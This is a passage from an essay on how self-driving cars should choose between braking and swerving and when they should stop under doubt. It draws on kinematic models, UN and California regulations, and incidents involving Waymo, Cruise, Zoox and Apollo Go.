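In this case, braking removes almost three-quarters of the car's kinetic energy. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, whom Davnall quotes, found that a pedestrian's risk of dying is more than five times higher at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h. If the car steers instead of braking, it has moved only 1.3 metres aside when it reaches the obstacle, and hits it at full speed.

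The model overstates how well steering works, though, because the front wheels take time to turn and the car takes time to respond. Once the car has moved 2 metres aside, it is also still travelling sideways at 16 km/h, so it has to steer back before it leaves the next lane too. To allow for both problems, the table assumes that steering takes effect 0.3 seconds later than braking, an invented figure, and that the car straightens up within the same 2 metres.

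The correction in the last row goes the other way, because a car can brake while it steers. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the tyres can provide 7 m/s² in total and steering uses 5 m/s², about 4.9 m/s² is left for braking.

| Manoeuvre | Distance from 50 km/h | Distance from 108 km/h | Needs less room than stopping above |
|---|---|---|---|
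| Brake to a stop | 13.8 m | 64.3 m | – |
| Steer 2 m aside | 12.4 m | 26.8 m | 45 km/h |
| Steer 2 m aside after a 0.3 s delay | 16.6 m | 35.8 m | 60 km/h |
| Steer 2 m aside and straighten up | 17.6 m | 37.9 m | 64 km/h |
| Steer 2 m aside and straighten up, after a 0.3 s delay | 21.7 m | 46.9 m | 79 km/h |
| Steer 2 m aside while braking at 4.9 m/s² | 10.5 m | 24.9 m | 35 km/h |

None of these rows includes loss of grip, which is Davnall's main worry. The last row uses all the grip the tyres have, so a little gravel could start a slide. Treating the car as a point is also a crude simplification. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) compared four mathematical models of a vehicle, and the three simplest, including a point mass, gave inaccurate results for when steering has to begin in some conditions.

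Even so, Davnall seems mostly right about town driving. At 50 km/h, a swerve with either a realistic delay or a proper recovery takes more room than an emergency stop. On fast roads, following her advice can lead to a collision that swerving would avoid. At 108 km/h, a car needs only 47 metres to get round the obstacle, even with both the delay and the recovery included. If the obstacle appears 50 metres ahead and the car only brakes, it hits the obstacle at about 51 km/h.

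For high speeds, Davnall writes that if a car would still hit the obstacle at over 50 mph after braking perfectly, any swerve sharp enough to miss it would be "absurdly risky". A car doing 108 km/h is in that position when the obstacle is less than about 29 metres away. At 29 metres, moving 2 metres aside in time takes roughly 4.4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which the tyres can provide, but straightening up within the same 2 metres takes twice as much, which is beyond their grip. So her claim holds if a barrier or another car is close beside the path, but looks too strong if the car has an empty lane to drift into.

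### When a swerve would miss everyone

Her conclusion also covers more cases than her dilemma, in which the car hits something on either path. She concludes that a self-driving car should never prefer to swerve when its own motion is the main source of danger, and this includes cases where a swerve might miss everyone.

In her example, an empty car is driving along a straight road with flat verges when the only pedestrian steps out in front of it. She argues that the car should swerve only if it is certain that the car can turn sharply enough, that the grip is consistent, and that the verge has no hidden bumps or ditches. This demand for certainty is hard to reconcile with the start of her argument, which treated the choice as a comparison of risks. If braking would almost certainly lead to an impact, swerving only has to be less dangerous than braking.

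There is also nobody in the car, so rolling into a ditch would wreck only the car, and preferring property damage to injury is one of the least controversial rules that Goodall proposed. The main argument against swerving is that the car could skid sideways into the pedestrian. At 50 km/h with 10 metres left, that risk seems to be reason enough not to swerve, because braking already gives the pedestrian a good chance of surviving. At 108 km/h with 40 metres left, braking alone leads to an impact at about 66 km/h, and swerving looks like the better choice.

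### Tests of emergency steering and braking

Recent simulations also support steering when there is room for it. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulated a car approaching a T-junction blocked by a slow truck. The simulations covered 1,165 cases on a dry road, with speeds from 30 to 72 km/h and times to impact from a quarter of a second to almost three seconds. Emergency braking alone prevented the collision in 45% of cases, while strategies that included steering prevented it in 81% and reduced the mean impact speed from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h.

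The true advantage is probably smaller. By the paper's stopping formula, a car travelling at 72 km/h on that road needs about one second of warning to stop in time. Yet the car that only braked failed in 13% of the cases with more than 1.3 seconds of warning, so it may not have braked as well as a car can in a good emergency stop. Arab and colleagues also assumed that the car's sensors detect the road and everything on it, so they did not test Davnall's point about missing information. In a separate set of eight tests, dodging never worked when the gap beside the truck was narrow, while braking worked half the time.

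Tests with a real car use lower speeds. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) made an experimental electric car travelling at 18 to 25 km/h steer round an obstacle that appeared suddenly. In the hardest test, the car had 1.4 seconds before impact. A standard planner could not find a workable path, but the car avoided the obstacle with the help of a second planner that imitates a human driver turning the wheel sharply.

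In the fastest tests, the software sped the car up because it could not steer sharply enough at its original speed. This was the opposite of Davnall's advice, and it was hardly necessary, since at 25 km/h with 1.4 seconds to go, the obstacle is about 10 metres away, and by the simple model above the car could have stopped in 3.5 metres. The tests show that an automated car can swerve suddenly, but also that an ordinary planner easily fails to find such a manoeuvre in time.

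Human drivers tend to save steering for more urgent cases, at least according to the computer model in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025). When it has more time, the simulated driver brakes and stays in its lane, because moderate braking is enough to avoid the collision.

A car can make an emergency stop only if it recognises the danger first. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulations of a last-resort backup braking system. Of the collisions that braking could have avoided, the system ordered a stop in 99.95% when a vehicle ahead braked, but in only 75.8% when something crossed the car's path from the side. It also braked in 1.12% of the crossing trials where no collision was coming. Designers can make such a system more sensitive, but it will then brake unnecessarily more often,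 which could cause a rear-end collision if somebody is close behind.

### Wet roads and tailgaters

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Patrick Lin (2016) questions whether a car can escape hard choices by braking. He points out that slamming on the brakes can be dangerous on a wet road or with a tailgater. The car might do better to steer round the obstacle, or to drive over it if it is small. Lin expects the reply that braking works in most emergencies, even if it makes a few worse, but he is wary of settling the question by adding up cases.

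Lin gives the example of a deer appearing on the road. The best response depends on whether gentle braking would be enough, whether a heavy truck is following, and what the animal is. Hitting a squirrel may be safer than swerving violently, but hitting a deer or a cow can harm the passengers more than a spin would. Swerving may also take the car into a ditch or a tree on one side, or oncoming traffic on the other. Lin concludes that it is unclear whether braking is the safest default.

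Davnall could cite the same list to support her own view, since the car may be unable to answer each of these questions. But some questions are much easier than others. Lin notes that automated cars could already tell whether the oncoming lane was empty, and suggests they might move slightly into it when hard braking would be dangerous.

The simple model partly supports him about wet roads. If heavy rain halves the grip for both braking and steering, the stopping distance from 50 km/h doubles to about 28 metres, while the swerving distance grows by only 41%, to about 18 metres. But rain also makes a skid more likely, which the model ignores. Arab and colleagues found that, with one second to impact, neither steering nor braking could prevent the collision at any speed they tested once friction fell below 0.3 (a dry road is about 1), which is roughly the grip of packed snow or ice.

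Davnall accepts that tailgating is a serious problem but thinks people exaggerate it. The two vehicles are travelling at about the same speed when the first one brakes, so the second usually hits it fairly gently, and the boot absorbs part of the impact. A simple calculation partly supports her. Suppose both vehicles brake at 7 m/s² and the driver behind reacts after one second. The car in front loses 7 m/s during that second. After that they slow down equally, so the difference in speed peaks at about 25 km/h. If the driver takes two seconds to react, it peaks at about 50 km/h. The difference is larger still if the vehicle behind is a loaded lorry with weaker brakes, and because the lorry is much heavier, the car takes most of the shock.

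In her own example, a tarpaulin blows off a vehicle in the next lane and lands in front of a car with a large truck close behind. The default of braking hard is wrong here, because the best outcome is for the car to brake less sharply and hit the tarpaulin. But she worries about letting the car decide which objects are "worth the risk" of hitting, because every car with the same software would repeat a mistake in that judgement. She therefore leans towards a general policy of braking hard, and adds that whoever was following too closely is at fault for a rear-end collision.

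Even if the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end collision, passengers in the car ahead can still get whiplash. A self-driving car can also vary how hard it brakes. It can measure the distance and speed of a truck behind it far more easily than it can tell whether a pedestrian is drunk. If braking at 5 m/s² is enough to stop in time for what is ahead, braking at 7 m/s² only gives the truck driver less time to react.

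Crash statistics don't show how common this problem is. In a review of automated driving in Europe, Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis (2026) report that automatic emergency braking reduces rear-end collisions by up to 52%. This is good evidence that cars with the feature hit fewer vehicles in front of them. But Lin's objection concerns cars that brake and are struck from behind, and those collisions could increase even if the total number of rear-end collisions fell.

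### When UN rules let a car evade

Regulators have allowed evasive maneuvers under strict conditions. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car while a person stays ready to take over. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, before the broader UN rules of 2026. The 2023 version raised the original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

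An emergency begins when the car can no longer avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². At 108 km/h, that means a stationary obstacle about 90 metres ahead. The car then has to respond by braking, up to full force if necessary, by evading, or by doing both. If it evades, it normally has to stay within its lane. It may cross a lane marking only if it meets three conditions:

1. Crossing is at least as safe for the car's occupants and other road users as avoiding the danger by braking.
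2. The manoeuvre does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
3. It does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake "unmanageably".

The car also needs enough information about what is in front, beside and behind it to judge these things. If its sensors can detect a danger before it becomes an emergency, the car should aim to deal with it without leaving the lane.

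These rules apply on roads where steering is most useful, because speeds are high and there is no crowded pavement to swerve into. They also address much of Davnall's concern about missing information, because a car that cannot detect what is in the next lane has to stay out of it.

Engineers still have to interpret some of this wording. The first condition compares evasion with avoiding the danger by braking, but evasion matters most when braking can't avoid it. A sensible reading would compare evasion with braking as hard as possible and accepting a slower crash. The third condition gives no numerical limit for "unmanageably", although the same regulation sets one for ordinary lane changes, where the vehicle behind should not have to decelerate at more than 3 m/s². Another clause requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. On a motorway with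 a clear lane beside the car, that seems to favour steering.

The regulation also suggests safety models that set a benchmark for the crashes a good system should be able to prevent. In these models, the car responds only by braking. When Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) added an evasive lane change to one of them, the benchmark became more demanding, especially when a car was closing fast on a much slower vehicle. This fits the simple model, where the advantage of steering grows with the closing speed. If regulators adopted the tougher benchmark, a car that only brakes could fail to meet it.

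### Hölzer's case for braking by default

Hölzer draws a firmer conclusion from the same regulation, arguing in a December 2025 article that braking must be the default response in a crash. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but states that the views in the article are his own. Carmakers would benefit from a rule that is easy to build and to defend in court, which is a reason to check his reasoning carefully but not to dismiss it.

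Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving requires a car to avoid and reduce harm. Hölzer argues that swerving doesn't count as reducing harm unless the car can foresee the result well enough. The UN regulation's conditions require the same foresight more explicitly. The Act looks more permissive because it also allows a car to weigh one legal interest against another.

The UN regulation assumes that a human driver can take over, and the German Act does not. Hölzer argues that this makes no practical difference moments before impact, when it is too late to hand over control.

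To justify a swerve, the car would have to estimate the added risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Other road users, including some the car has not detected, may react unpredictably. Leaving the road brings further hazards, such as loose surfaces, obstacles and rolling over. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake until they can manage these uncertainties. His position is more open to change than that of Davnall, who thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone could ever reasonably require a car to swerve.

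His second argument is about fairness. If real dilemmas occur, he expects most of them to start with somebody breaking the law, and he finds it questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger. This is a good reason not to swerve into a bystander on the pavement to save someone who ran into the road. It is a weaker reason not to swerve into an empty lane. If an oncoming driver strays across the centre line, a car that brakes in its own lane leaves its law-abiding passengers in the path of the person at fault.

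Hölzer also claims that braking fits Paulo and Kirchmair's own recommendations, which make risk reduction the overarching principle. He says braking is the most effective way to follow it because it minimises uncertainty and adds no new dangers that the car cannot control. He adds that not swerving interferes less with events, though that is a separate moral question. But a predictable outcome can still be harmful. A car at 108 km/h that brakes for an obstacle 50 metres ahead will fairly predictably hit it at about 51 km/h. Swerving into a clear lane is less predictable but may well be less harmful. At low speeds, reducing uncertainty and reducing harm rarely conflict, since braking makes the crash both more predictable and milder.

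Braking can be the "default" in two senses. In Goodall's proposal, the car brakes as a last resort, after the rules and the safety metric have failed. For Hölzer and the UN regulation, the car brakes unless it has good evidence that evading is at least as safe. The second version is easier to defend because it keeps most of the benefit of braking in town and still lets a car move into an empty lane on a motorway.

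Braking by default also makes Goodall's instruction to "brake and evade" much easier to program. An engineer doesn't have to decide who should bear the risk of a swerve, because the car may leave its lane only if it expects to hit nobody. On Goodall's bridge, where the oncoming bus leaves no clear space, the car would brake and stay in its lane. Davnall admits that braking does little against a heavy vehicle moving under its own power, though it gives the other driver more room to correct and makes the car easier to turn if a gap opens.

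The rule could lead to more deaths than swerving would, as Lin's version of the bridge case shows. A car meets a school bus on a narrow road beside a cliff, with 30 people in the two vehicles. Lin supposes that each of them has a one in three chance of dying if the car brakes and hits the bus, so the expected number of deaths is ten. Driving off the cliff would kill only the car's single occupant. A car that may swerve only into clear space would hit the bus, even with 60 people on board.

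## Stopping when no collision is imminent

A car that reaches a junction with failed traffic lights has a much less urgent problem than one facing a school bus on a cliff road. Nothing is about to hit it, and its software may have minutes to work out what to do. Goodall's instruction to brake still applies if the right action is uncertain, but here braking only gives the software more time to decide, while other people have to queue behind the car or steer round it.

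### From a doubt to a stop

The automated vehicle rules that California adopted in April 2026 define most of the terms engineers use for such a stop. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a minimal risk condition as the same stable stop as in the European definition, and the fallback as the manoeuvre that gets the car there. A remote assistant is a person elsewhere who gives the car information, advice or a new goal but does not steer or brake it. Anyone who steers or brakes the car from a distance is a remote driver and has to meet stricter licensing requirements.

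Companies arrange the details differently, but at the dead traffic lights a typical sequence would be:

1. The software flags that the situation may not fit its rules and slows the car, which gives the sensors longer to look.
2. It sends a question to a remote assistant, along with camera images and the car's speed.
3. The assistant answers, for example by confirming that the lights are out. The car's own software still plans the path and still brakes for a pedestrian.
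4. If the answer settles the matter, the car drives on.
5. If nobody answers, or the answer doesn't help, the car enters a minimal risk condition, at the kerb if it can get there and otherwise in its lane.
6. It waits until the software finds a way forward, remote staff move it, or somebody arrives to drive or tow it away.

Because no collision is imminent, the car can brake gently. Braking at 2 m/s², it needs about 7 seconds and 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, more than three times the distance of an emergency stop. From 108 km/h it needs 15 seconds and 225 metres, so on a fast road the software has to flag a doubt long before the car reaches its cause.

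California's definition of the fallback doesn't quite fit a gap in a car's rules. The fallback applies when a failure stops the system driving reliably or when the car leaves its operational design domain. A working car on a mapped street in good weather can meet a situation that its rules don't cover without either happening. The definition of a remote assistant fits better, because it covers a car that meets a situation it cannot manage. A lawyer could also stretch the definition of a failure, which includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

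California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires a company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their design domain, but also to describe how they react when they are outside it. Both requirements make sense, because fog can come down mid-trip and immediately put a car outside its domain. The car still has to drive somewhere safe in conditions that its designers excluded. An official detour can also take a heavy truck outside its domain, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025).

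### How software detects that its rules may not fit

Engineers use several kinds of check to find indirect signs of whether a rule is adequate, because no sensor measures this.

A monitor is a separate program that checks the rest of the software and reports when something goes outside set limits. It can check that the camera and the radar place a lorry in the same spot, or that the lane markings match the map. In a planner with ranked rules, it can report that no trajectory satisfies all of them, or that the rules do not rank either of the best two options above the other. A simple timer also helps, because if the car has made no progress for 20 seconds on a road that looks clear, something is probably wrong, even if no other check has found it.

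Perception software can give each object a label and a confidence score, such as "traffic cone" with a score of 0.93, and the planner can treat anything below a chosen score as unknown. The score is useful only if the software is calibrated, meaning that about 93 of every 100 objects labeled as cones with that score really are cones. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern networks tend to be overconfident. A simple rescaling fixed much of the problem, but engineers fit this correction to familiar data, so it may not hold in an unfamiliar scene.

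A self-driving car needs a separate check for unfamiliar scenes, because a network trained on a fixed list of labels will assign one of them to any input. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel (2017) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and it identified the noise as a digit with 91% confidence. Engineers can measure how far an input lies from the training data. They can also train several networks separately and compare their answers, which usually differ more when a scene is unfamiliar.

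But an unfamiliar scene is not always a gap. A carnival float looks very odd to a camera, yet the rule against hitting things covers it perfectly well. A police officer whose last signal may have expired looks entirely normal. The checks therefore suit some kinds of gap much better than others:

| Kind of gap | Check most likely to catch it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the situation | A test for unfamiliar inputs, or a timer | A new situation made up of familiar objects, such as a rolling road block |
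| Two rules conflict | A monitor that reports when no trajectory satisfies both | A conflict that the ranking has already resolved wrongly, as with the school buses |
| A rule's wording is unclear | Hardly any, unless engineers foresaw the doubtful case | Most of them |
| The facts are uncertain | Low confidence, or sensors that disagree | A confident mistake |

Any check can flag an ordinary scene and stop the car needlessly, or miss a real gap and let the car drive on, as happened with Waymo's cars in the closed freeway lanes that led to its November 2026 recall. Making a check more sensitive reduces the misses but increases the needless stops, as with emergency braking systems.

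Needless stops can easily outnumber useful ones, even with a monitor that seems accurate. In an invented example, a fleet makes 100,000 decisions, and continuing would be wrong in 100 of them. The monitor catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, which adds 999 false alarms. Continuing would therefore be wrong in only 90 of the 1,089 flagged decisions, or about 8.3%.

### How much doubt justifies a stop

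Whether 8.3% is enough depends on what each mistake costs. Let S be the cost of stopping, W the cost of wrongly continuing, and p the probability that continuing is wrong. If the car stops, the cost is S whether or not the doubt was justified. If it continues, the cost is W with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is pW. The car should stop when:

pW > S, or in other words p > S/W

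Suppose W is 50. On a quiet side street, a stopped car is a small nuisance and S might be 1, so the car should stop at any doubt above 2%. In the middle lane of an urban ring road, where a stationary car can cause a serious crash, S might be 10, which raises the threshold to 20%. The monitor's flag at 8.3% therefore justifies a stop on the side street but not on the ring road. On the ring road, the car can still respond to the flag by slowing a little, leaving more room in front and heading for the next exit while a remote assistant looks at the scene.

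These numbers are based on a fixed W, which is a big simplification. Driving into a closed lane at 100 km/h is much more likely to kill a worker than driving into it at 30 km/h. If W on the ring road is 500 instead of 50, the threshold falls back to 2% and the car should stop there too. A faster road raises both S and W, and the threshold goes up only if S rises by a larger factor than W.

The formula also assumes that stopping removes the danger, but a car that stops in rising water may still be in danger. If a fraction r of the harm remains after a stop, the threshold for stopping becomes S/(W(1 − r)). If half the harm remains, the threshold on the side street rises from 2% to 4%.

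The same costs can guide the choice between monitors. The table uses the earlier 100,000 decisions and adds a less sensitive monitor, which catches 50 of the 100 wrong decisions but flags only 0.1% of the others.

| Monitor | Wrong decisions caught | Needless stops | Total cost if S = 1 | Total cost if S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 999 | 1,589 | 11,390 |
| Less sensitive | 50 | 100 | 2,650 | 4,000 |
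| None | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The sensitive monitor is clearly best on side streets, but on the ring road it does more harm than having no monitor, because it unnecessarily stops the car in fast traffic about a thousand times. A company that tunes its software on quiet streets and then uses it unchanged on faster roads could cause this harm.

In some places, no amount of doubt justifies stopping. On a level crossing, S may exceed W, which puts the threshold above 100%. The car should then clear the tracks even if it will almost certainly break a rule on the far side.

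Goodall's default has no threshold, which amounts to setting S at zero. Since software is always slightly uncertain, a car that followed the default literally would hardly move. Goodall raised much the same complaint about Asimov's first law. To use his default, an engineer has to decide how much uncertainty justifies stopping, which requires judging how bad it is to stop.

Companies may also set the threshold for stopping too low. A crash brings them lawsuits and sometimes a ban, so they bear much of W, while most of S falls on the people queued behind the car. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore stop its cars too often.

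### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco. According to the Cyprus Mail, Waymo cars got stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on, and the company halted its service until the next day.

The cars did have a rule to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software occasionally sent requests for a person to confirm what the car had detected before it crossed. The blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo's figure covers only successful crossings, so it doesn't give a failure rate without a matching count of stalled cars.

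This can happen quickly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per question, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening the cars send 10 a minute, and each gets an answer in about half a minute. In a blackout they send 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 questions are waiting, and a new one will take five and a half minutes to answer. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new questions, but by then much of the fleet is standing still.

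The delay changes what the car should do. If S grows in proportion to the wait, it rises from 1 to 11, and with W at 50 the threshold rises from 2% to 22%. A car with a 5% doubt about whether to cross should ask on a normal evening, but during the blackout it should probably take its turn and go. This is less certain because W is also higher at a dark junction full of confused drivers. Still, a fixed rule about when to ask cannot be right both on a normal evening and during a blackout. Waymo said that its confirmation process dated from its early deployment and that it was refining the process to match its current scale.

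Its other fix was to give the cars "specific power outage context", which should reduce uncertainty about whether a signal is really dark. On a normal day, one dark signal might mean that the camera has missed a light, but when the whole district is known to have lost power, another dark signal is probably real. The weak point in the blackout was a check on the facts that depended on having enough people to answer. The existing rule was adequate, and no part had broken.

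Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and to require a backup for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Both want further permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. The queue for remote help is a reason to agree, since a company that can answer every question from ten cars during a blackout may not be able to do so for a thousand. An earthquake could be worse than a blackout, because it might take down the mobile network and cut the cars off from their remote assistants.

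### Wuhan and Cruise

More than 100 robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan in an outage that police and media reported on 1 April 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, police said reports of halted cars began arriving around 9 p.m. They preliminarily attributed the outage to a "system malfunction", which they did not explain. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, which had hundreds of them in the city.

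One passenger's car stopped after turning a corner. The screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out. Other passengers were afraid to leave because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries.

As far as anyone has said, the outage was a malfunction. Nothing suggests that the cars met a situation their rules didn't cover, so it is no evidence about gaps in the rules. The outage is still good evidence about S, because a car stopped in the middle lane is just as dangerous whether a malfunction or a cautious ethical rule stopped it.

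It also shows a problem with treating each stop separately. When more than a hundred cars halt at about the same time, the stops probably share a cause. Together they can be far more than a hundred times as disruptive as one stop, because the cars block each other's way out and the company runs short of staff to send. The same would happen if an update lowered every car's confidence in identifying the same ordinary road sign.

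In the Cruise case, by contrast, the danger came from moving after a stop. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. In a November recall report, Cruise told NHTSA that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying put. The Cyprus Mail reports that regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations.

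Cruise's cars were programmed to move out of the traffic lane after a crash, which is sensible in most cases because a damaged car in a lane is a hazard. Here the software misjudged what had happened, which was a fault in perception. Even so, a rule that made the car check underneath itself before moving would have prevented the dragging.

The threshold applies to this decision too. S is the harm from staying in the lane, and W is the enormous harm of dragging someone who is under the car. If S is 10 and W is 10,000, the car should stay where it is whenever the probability that someone is under it exceeds 0.1%. Stopping at the kerb is usually better than stopping in the lane, but the car has to drive to get there, and after a collision the software may have very little information about what is around or beneath the car.

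### Braking hard for no reason

A car's emergency system can also stop it needlessly. A shadow or a plastic bag, for example, might make the car brake as hard as it would to avoid a real collision.

NHTSA has treated braking when no collision is imminent as a safety defect. In December 2022, after other vehicles had rear-ended three Cruise cars, it began investigating reports that the company's cars braked inappropriately hard or became immobilised. In August 2024 Cruise recalled about 1,200 cars over hard braking, and NHTSA closed the case. In May 2024 the agency began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two motorcyclists hit test cars that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles the following year.

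These cases count against a very cautious default. A car that brakes too readily can be defective, so a manufacturer cannot assume that braking is legally safe just because it is cautious.

California has started to collect data on hard braking. Under its new testing rules, a company must report each time a car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses 3 m/s or more. The report must give the drop in speed, the distance to whatever triggered the braking, and how the software classified it, which can be "no recognized object". Companies also report the miles they drive, so the DMV can calculate how often each fleet brakes hard without identifying an object. These entries don't prove that the braking was needless, because the software may have failed to recognize something real.

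The requirement covers only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. The usual limit in California's residential and business districts is 25 mph, so the figures will leave out a lot of the needless braking on city streets. They do cover the faster roads, where S is higher.

### The American warning

In an 8 July open letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency said it would meet with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and that it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

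The letter covers both kinds of error. A car that drives into an emergency scene has failed to detect that it can't keep driving normally. A car in front of an ambulance may have detected a problem and stopped in its way, or it may not have moved aside. NHTSA gave no counts, so the letter doesn't show which error is more common.

The agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use the term for a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, as opposed to one with a broken part, so these incidents are closer to gaps than to the Wuhan outage. NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". This seems fair, because designers should foresee a fire engine even if they can be forgiven for not foreseeing a rolling road block.

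The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that the letter names no company, but suggests that the details point to Waymo. In *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026), emergency officials from cities such as San Francisco and Austin complain of cars that freeze on active roads, and say that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, appear to be "backsliding". This is the officials' impression rather than a measured trend, but it is plausible, since a larger fleet will meet more fire engines even if each car drives as well as before.

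The letter sets no technical requirement. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major guidance for developers since 2017. Until the agency finishes the standards and guidance, the detailed American rules on stopping come from the states.

### California's rules

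California's emergency-response provisions for driverless cars took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. A company that runs driverless cars must keep a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. An official standing next to a car must also be able to reach someone by voice within 30 seconds. The staff who answer must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or have it move as the official directs.

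Officials can also close an area to automated vehicles by sending the company a message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars already inside must leave. With this system, a car doesn't have to recognise a fire scene itself if a dispatcher has marked it on the map. But the system won't help in the first minutes of an emergency, before anyone has had time to send a message, or with a car that has already stopped because it can't find a path.

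Since the same date, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the car seemed dangerous.

The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials. The problem in San Francisco was answering the cars, and the section on remote assistants sets no time limit for that. It requires a company to explain how it decides how many assistants to have available. The company must also describe its response times in its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are acceptably safe. An assistant needs a driving licence and training for each type of request. These provisions let the DMV question a company that plans only for normal evenings, but they leave the staffing level to the company.

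The rules on where to stop are flexible too. A company that wants to offer rides has to describe how its cars come to a controlled stop after a failure, including how they move a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable". That qualification is reasonable, because a car with a failed steering motor may be unable to leave its lane, but it also means that a car can stop in an active lane and still comply.

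California makes up for some of this by requiring reports when a driverless test car becomes immobilised. They include:

- how many minutes the car stood there before a person drove it, and the speed limit of the road;
- what the software and the remote staff tried, and how the car finally left the lane;
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, or interfered with an emergency scene;
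- whether it stood on railway tracks;
- whether other cars from the same company had stopped within 50 metres at the same time.

This comes close to a measurement of S. Here the DMV can tell a two-minute stop on a 25 mph street from a forty-minute stop outside a fire station, which a simple count of stops would not allow. The reporting duty starts 120 days after the rules take effect, which is late August 2026 if they took effect when California approved them on 28 April. A company that applies to carry paying passengers without a driver must also submit a summary of the previous 12 months.

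### The UN rules and their legal status

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules did not take effect immediately. UN News expected that to take about a month, but the official notification gives a different timetable for the main text, UN Regulation No. 185.

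The United Nations (2026) sent that notification to the member countries on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation is adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It takes effect on adoption, so it cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027.

The forum also adopted a companion text, a global technical regulation, under a separate treaty to which the United States belongs. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country starts its own process to bring all or part of such a regulation into national law, and a country that decides it cannot do so explains why in writing. American companies therefore have no duty to follow the regulation unless the United States writes it into domestic rules.

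Both texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" where engineers usually write "minimal risk condition". In late drafting papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table of tests. The new wording is more accurate, because a car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road has reduced some risks, but not to the minimum.

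The rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. If that person is absent or fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, which sells security software to carmakers. The rules therefore require a fallback, but they don't specify how much doubt should trigger it.

The forum mostly left such numbers to manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on a company's safety management, safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks. A manufacturer can choose its own threshold for stopping if it can defend the choice. This suits a threshold that varies so much between roads, but regulators must be able to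 judge whether the defence is sound.

Remote assistance is on the drafting group's list of subjects that the first version of the UN rules doesn't address, though the group may take it up later. For now, the rules can require a car to be competent without requiring anyone to respond to its requests for help.

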